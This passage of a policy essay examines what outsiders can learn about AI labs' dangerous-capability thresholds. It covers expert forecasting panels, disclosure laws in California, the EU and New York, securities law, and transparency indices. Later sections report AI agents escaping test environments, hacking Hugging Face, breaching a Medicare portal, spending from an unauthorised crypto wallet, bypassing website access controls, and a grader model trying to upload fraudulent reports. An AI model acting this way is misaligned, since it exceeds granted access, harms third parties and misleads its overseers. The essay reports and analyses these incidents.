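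Something similar happened in a spring 2026 survey. The median expert forecast that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours at the time. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). METR's evaluators presumably had a good idea of the answer while some panellists were still forecasting.

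### A question that many people misread

LEAP's most quoted result was about the overall speed of progress. In the survey, experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would eventually choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of progress by 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 20% to say so if it didn't. Their best forecast of the panel's vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others did too, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

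The institute corrected its wording in November 2025. It defended the question, arguing that anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. It also pointed out that its main findings didn't depend on this question, and titotal accepted that point.

A commenter noted that LEAP's question resembled Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which asks respondents for their own opinion and for a prediction of what others will say. LEAP asked only for the prediction. titotal recommended asking for both, which would be sensible for questions about labs, because what a panellist believes about a model could easily differ from what they expect others to conclude.

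### When the experts work at the lab

Two projects questioned lab employees alongside other experts, and their findings seem to conflict. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

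Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had forecast ten points higher than the other industry panellists, the industry average would have risen by less than three points, which could easily go undetected in a comparison this small.

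LEAP also asked different questions, mostly about measurable things such as electricity use and the share of work done with AI, and lab staff may know little more about these than anyone else. Explosive growth depends more on what happens inside the labs. Lab researchers might expect it because of what they have seen, or because people who expect it are more likely to join a lab. Only scored forecasts could show which explanation is right.

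Staff at top AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the lab staff who did respond about twice as much weight. This correction assumes that they resemble the colleagues who didn't respond, so it fails if the people who know the most are also the ones whose employers least want them to talk.

Confidentiality agreements limit what lab employees can say. Even a forecast given without reasons can reveal a secret. If an employee's forecast of a declaration jumps from 5% to 90% in a month, something has obviously happened. The employee can't explain the jump, which undermines Delphi in particular because panellists are supposed to revise their forecasts in response to each other's reasons. The other panellists would see only an unexplained outlier, and the employee would feel pressure to move back towards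 the group. With the lab's permission, an organiser could let staff explain their forecasts in a closed session and publish only the combined forecast.

Leaving out experts' names might not protect them. If six people worked on a model's biology tests, a manager who reads an anonymous comment about those tests can probably guess who wrote it. Publishing only the median answer from a larger group is safer, but it leaves out the experts' reasons, and a single well-informed person affects the median less than other averages.

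Employees who own shares in the company may also have a reason to misreport their forecasts. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. Suppose a panel pays $1,000 per Brier point, and an employee who believes 60% reports 40%. The false report costs them 0.2² × $1,000, or $40 on average. If they own $5 million of stock, a fall of one thousandth of a percent in the share price would cost them $50. It isn't clear whether they would report too high or too low, since investors could take a high forecast as a sign that the model is impressive or that regulators are about to delay it. One such false answer among twenty would move the average by only one percentage point, but all twenty employees may own the same stock and so have the same reason to misreport.

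Shared optimism does similar damage without any dishonesty. At Google, the people working on a project tended to bet on its success, and a lab's staff may overrate a model they built. If *n* people's errors each have variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the variance of their average error is:

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*]

If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty colleagues are only about as accurate as two people whose errors are independent, and adding a hundred more would hardly help. Replacing ten of the twenty with outside evaluators who have seen the same evidence would help more. If the evaluators' errors were just as correlated with one another but uncorrelated with the staff's, the panel would be about as accurate as between three and four independent people. Few outsiders have that kind of access, although METR's reviewers interviewed staff inside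 Anthropic in 2026.

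## What must AI labs report by law, and who sees it?

Lab employees often can't tell a forecasting panel what they know, but a law can make the lab report it. Current laws make labs publish information about the models they release. Labs must also report some information about models they keep in-house, but mostly to government offices, which keep it confidential.

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act are both in force as of December 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A US federal order required reporting from October 2023 to January 2025, and Congress hasn't replaced it. Labs that sell shares also have duties to their investors under securities law.

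### What California makes labs publish

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

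A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control.

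The lab chooses its own capability thresholds but must describe them in the framework. The lab must also follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. During that time, forecasters could be predicting whether a model will cross a threshold that the lab has already changed.

A lab must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, and a system card can serve as the report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. But the law counts a model as released only when the lab makes it available to third parties, and lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A lab can therefore find that a new model has crossed a threshold and let its whole staff work with it without having to publish a transparency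 report.

Labs may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also bans labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab's public denial that a model is dangerous should therefore be somewhat better evidence than its silence.

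### What counts as an incident

Every covered developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

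There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

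Crossing a capability threshold isn't on the list.

The definition also leaves out some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured. The fourth category looks like the closest fit, but its extra requirement about catastrophic risk makes it hard to satisfy.

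This partly results from late changes to the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. One amendment limited certain types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

The public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Even those copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

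From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models this large, so almost any technical detail could identify the lab. I expect the first report to contain little more than counts.

### The confidential summaries of internal risk

The most useful part of SB 53 for forecasting thresholds is a reporting duty that covers models used only inside the lab. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the lab notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Labs submit them through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which also accepts incident reports.

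If a lab sends its summaries on January 1 and April 1, and a model crosses a threshold on January 2, the state might hear about it 89 days later. It might not hear at all, because the law only requires the lab to summarise whatever assessments it has made, and the summary doesn't have to name a model or give a yes-or-no answer on each threshold.

Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the annual report on incidents doesn't have to cover them.

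An earlier version of the bill would have required labs to publish their assessments of internal models. The September 2025 amendments replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries. The Legislature said secrecy was needed because the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to hide how a model helped someone design a weapon, but a much weaker one for hiding the fact that a model crossed the lab's weapons threshold, since labs already announce this when they release such models.

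### Who can speak up under SB 53

SB 53 bars AI labs from retaliating against some employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules.

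Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can make disclosures anonymously. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except any that are about them.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. One amendment removed contractors, so the law wouldn't protect people like the Deloitte staff who graded Anthropic's 2025 biology trial. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

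These rules don't let employees share this information with a newspaper or a forecasting panel. Crossing a capability threshold may not even be reportable, because a lab can have a dangerous model, guard it well and obey every rule.

### How California has enforced its rules

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

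SB 53's requirement that labs follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but called the wording "ambiguous". It is harder to penalise a lab for breaking vague commitments, so the law may give lawyers a reason to make thresholds less precise.

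A lab can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework SB 53 requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

California's biggest case so far relies on older law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which allegedly involved about 700 AI agents over two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, court orders, and any profits from the alleged conduct.

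The state had already served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. A subpoena can demand far more than SB 53 does, but the company can resist it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents and sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua reports that he also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

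### What California may add

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but a model that only crossed a biological threshold would still not count.

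Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes much broader measures that state officials recommended on November 18: state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These are recommendations, which the Legislature would have to turn into law. California bills usually take effect the following January, and generally need a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom has already signed two auditing laws, but neither requires a lab to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029.

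A gradual approach can give lawmakers the evidence they need to write good rules, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 does this. But the report also says that California must do more to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far the state has largely had to trust labs' summaries, because it has no routine way to check them against the underlying tests.

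### The EU's rules go further before release

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for training computation at a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add other models. The rules apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based.

The first reporting duty under the EU's AI Act depends on how much computing power is used to train a model. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's limit, or of learning that a model will pass it, which can happen before training ends. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office receives the reports, and the Act requires it to protect confidential information.

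The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, normally by release day, a report on each model with its test results and the case for considering its risks acceptable. They also have deadlines for first reports of serious incidents:

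| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this list better than California's, but it's less clear whether the duty to report applies to a model that has never been on the market.

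The code also requires signatories to make a forecast that is very close to what outside forecasters want to know. Each lab defines tiers of risk, which work much like capability thresholds, and must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab has to explain its assumptions.

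The public may never see the estimates. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Purely internal use generally doesn't count as placing a model on the market, so a lab that never releases a model may not have to give the AI Office a full report on it.

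The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### New York copies much of California's law

The RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, while all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and disclose critical safety incidents.

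The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its definition of an incident again centres on actual harm and catastrophic risk, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Officials at a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will read what the labs report. Gov. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

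According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Soon several states could each hold confidential reports that the others can't see. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials compare labs, but the public still wouldn't see the reports.

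### The federal order of 2023 and the bills since

The strongest US rule on unreleased models came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report.

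Under the order, companies that were training a model, or planning to, had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which anyone who wilfully withholds required information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Federal officials could have learned about a dangerous model long before its release, but the order gave the public no right to see the reports.

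In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It never finalized the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Congress had not passed a replacement by early December 2026. One of the more demanding bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they had taken part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

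Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that outside evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

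Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. For forecasters, the most important part of a new version may be its clause on state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal act that overrides it could end the confidential summaries and possibly the public reports.

### What labs owe their investors

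US securities law can force a lab to reveal that a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though it has no rules about such thresholds. The law covers any company that sells shares. A company selling them to the general public must first publish a registration statement describing its business and main risks. It must then file regular reports and short notices of certain major events. Anyone can read these documents online.

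A private company can sell shares without publishing anything, as long as it doesn't defraud the buyers. So investors may learn things that the public doesn't.

The rules centre on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". For events that might not happen, courts weigh both the probability of the event and its size, under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

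An invented example shows why this is different from a safety duty. A lab worth $500 billion faces two risks:

- There is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold that would delay a product and cut the company's value by 4%, or $20 billion. The expected loss to shareholders is $6 billion.
- There is a 1% chance that the same model will enable an attack that does $1 trillion of damage to other people, for which courts would make the lab pay $50 billion. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $500 million.

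The attack is the bigger problem for the world, but on these numbers the delay matters twelve times as much to shareholders. SB 53 prioritizes harms like the attack over shareholder losses, and states that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage to property.

US law doesn't require companies to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it, and crossing a capability threshold isn't one of the events that require prompt notice. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, but that half-truths can. A lab may therefore be safe if it never mentions thresholds, but it could be liable if it falsely claims that all its models are below them.

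A warning can also mislead if the event it describes has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that security problems might occur when it had allegedly already found one. A lab that writes "our models could cross a dangerous threshold" after one has done so takes a similar risk. Forecasters should watch for filings that change from "could" to "has".

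Liability is strictest when a company sells shares under a registration statement. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or an omitted required fact, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Under Rule 10b-5, buyers must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Companies in an initial public offering also don't get the legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts accompanied by suitable warnings. The law therefore gives a lab a reason to disclose known dangers when it goes public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but also a reason to withhold its predictions.

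### Would the public find out?

The table takes a model that crosses its lab's own threshold, harms nobody and stays inside the company.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Would the public learn of the crossing? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not unless the lab releases the model | By release day, in the transparency report, subject to redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Probably not | After release at the earliest, if the lab has to publish a summary and the summary mentions it |
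| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not unless the lab releases the model | Around release, in the transparency report |
| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | No, although the federal government could have learned during training | Never under the order |
| US securities law | In force | Only if the lab files public reports and the crossing is material or its silence would make other statements misleading | Before a public share sale or in a later filing, with no deadline tied to the crossing |

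## How much have labs' reports revealed?

The law lets a lab keep quiet about most of what it finds in a model it hasn't released, but there is a well-known economic argument that it should disclose its findings anyway. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that a company that can prove the quality of its product will end up revealing it, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

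Suppose five labs each have a different safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each can prove its own. Customers know the range but not which lab has which grade. If every lab stays silent, customers assume each has the average grade, 3, so the lab with a 5 publishes. The average of the silent labs drops to 2.5, so the lab with a 4 publishes too. The lab with a 3 publishes next because the remaining average is 2, followed by the lab with a 2 because the average is now 1.5. The lab with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, because customers can already infer its grade.

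If AI labs behaved like this, nobody would need to pay insiders to trade or force labs to report.

### Why a lab's silence is hard to read

Outsiders usually don't know whether a lab has tested a model for a given danger. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Say a model has a 30% chance of being over a threshold, and a lab that has run the tests publishes a reassuring result but hides an alarming one. If everyone knows the lab has run them, silence means the model is over. If there is only a 50% chance that the lab has run them, a silent lab may simply have no results:

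P(over | silent) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

With a 20% chance that the lab has run the tests, the answer is 35%, hardly more than the 30% outsiders started with.

Silence can even be evidence against a crossing. In the earlier invented example of a lab that usually announces crossings, a year without a declaration lowered the chance of a crossing from 60% to 44%. To know which way to update, an outsider has to guess whether a lab tends to hide bad news or announce it. What counts as bad news is also unclear, since a model that can break into an operating system worries regulators but may impress investors.

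Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a company can prove its claims. A car maker can back its claims with a warranty, which costs it money if the car breaks down. A lab that describes its model as below a threshold offers nothing comparable, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model they can't use. California's ban on misleading statements makes lying riskier, but it excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

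Publishing can also help rivals, and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) worked out how that affects the decision to publish. If publishing harms each of the five labs as much as losing 1.2 grades would, the labs with a 5 and a 4 still publish. The lab with a 3 would be left with 1.8, so it does better to stay silent and let customers assume it has a 2, the average of the three silent labs.

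METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help competing developers move faster.

### Scores for transparency

A team led from Stanford University has scored AI developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

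The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time. All the companies in the 2024 index had agreed to take part. In 2025, the team also wrote reports for six companies that hadn't submitted their own, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows.

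Anthropic was one of the six, even though it had published the only human trial in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of biological risk tests. IBM earned its 95 for Granite 3.3, a family of small models far below the thresholds in this field. A high score therefore doesn't mean a company has published what a forecaster of dangerous capabilities needs.

The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2025 safety index that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

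In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani used public evidence to score 16 companies on whether they had kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, though a company could protect its weights well without publishing how.

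System cards are more useful to forecasters, but in 2025 several arrived late and one never came:

- OpenAI launched Deep Research on February 2 and published its system card on February 25.
- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, as an experimental release, about three weeks before publishing its model card.
- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card about six weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

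The Deep Research card contained the Medium rating for cybersecurity that AI Digest's survey had asked about. Paying customers had been using the system for just over three weeks before forecasters could see its rating. A similar delay for a new frontier model would now probably violate SB 53.

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examines how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It finds uneven progress and warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to private recipients.

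The number of problems a lab reports is a poor measure of either its openness or the danger its models pose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases of agents misbehaving that METR found in public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to use, which doesn't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Readers who punish Anthropic for publishing these cases would discourage other labs from doing the same.

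### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

A long report can still give weak support for its conclusions. On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend.

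Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That last criticism matters most to a forecaster, because a reassuring report is weak evidence if the lab would have written much the same thing about a dangerous model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure the risk is low before reading the report. If Anthropic would report low risk 90% of the time when that is true and 70% of the time when it isn't, the report should raise the reader's confidence only to 84%. The reassurance will also soon be out of date if it depends on limited capabilities, since Anthropic keeps training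 more capable models.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, but doing so made its monitoring look better. The missing parts of a redacted report could change a reader's opinion.

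Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions the same.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

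METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So outsiders without access to Anthropic's private documents could have watched what the model did in public and reached the same view by May. They can't do this for a model that stays inside the company, which is when they most need the lab's report.

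Outside review seems to improve the reports labs publish. METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the company to update the public version to resemble the later one. It expected a similar update after its review of the research section.

Anthropic has also volunteered information that makes it look bad. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report revealed much that the company didn't have to disclose. Anthropic disclosed that in one instance unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, and that it had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. It also listed ways its assessment could be wrong, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

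### OpenAI's agents and the delays in reporting them

OpenAI's record on incidents is easier to check because the incidents affected other organisations. In June 2026, one of its agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

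OpenAI had already disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face when, on August 26, it published a technical report on it alongside reports by two independent research firms. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers their findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Anthropic had admitted that its models had escaped a test environment too. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the incidents at both labs went further than the companies had first disclosed.

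Another case came out only because outsiders found it. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. A group of researchers published the evidence in early September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That would be a fair reason to leave a duplicate out of a list of examples, but anyone estimating how often agents get loose needs to count the repeats too.

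OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents (Fortune, 2026), though some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would go far enough. By September 17, OpenAI had published its first six reports under the framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, its disclosure page listed 19 cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned |
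|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Early September |
| Agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September |
| Model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | June 26 | By mid-October |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | July | July |
| Model used as a grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | October 6 | By mid-October |

Concealment explains only part of the delay. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four cases added in mid-October dated from June, and that OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another model that was grading the work didn't consistently mark this behaviour as a problem.

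Dye's uncertainty about what a company knows therefore applies inside the company too. This weakens rules like California's, where the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it, so a lab that searches its logs slowly gets more time. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should help it discover incidents sooner.

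### The numbers OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI needed less prompting to publish figures on how well its agents do research. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI posted on November 18, estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

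These figures are valuable because they come from real work inside a lab and were only weeks old. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method for the comparison, and that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Such a change could shift the overall success rate, because between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

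Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. Their overall completion rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if easy tasks grew from 26% of the work to 72%. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, so agents probably did improve, but OpenAI's figures don't show by how much.

OpenAI gave no date for its next update, so it is risky to base a forecast question on the series. A question on whether the rate will pass 60% by June could be void if the company changes its method again or stops publishing. OpenAI has proposed that all labs publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those indicators would be far more useful to forecasters if they had a fixed method and timetable.

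### What legal pressure has added

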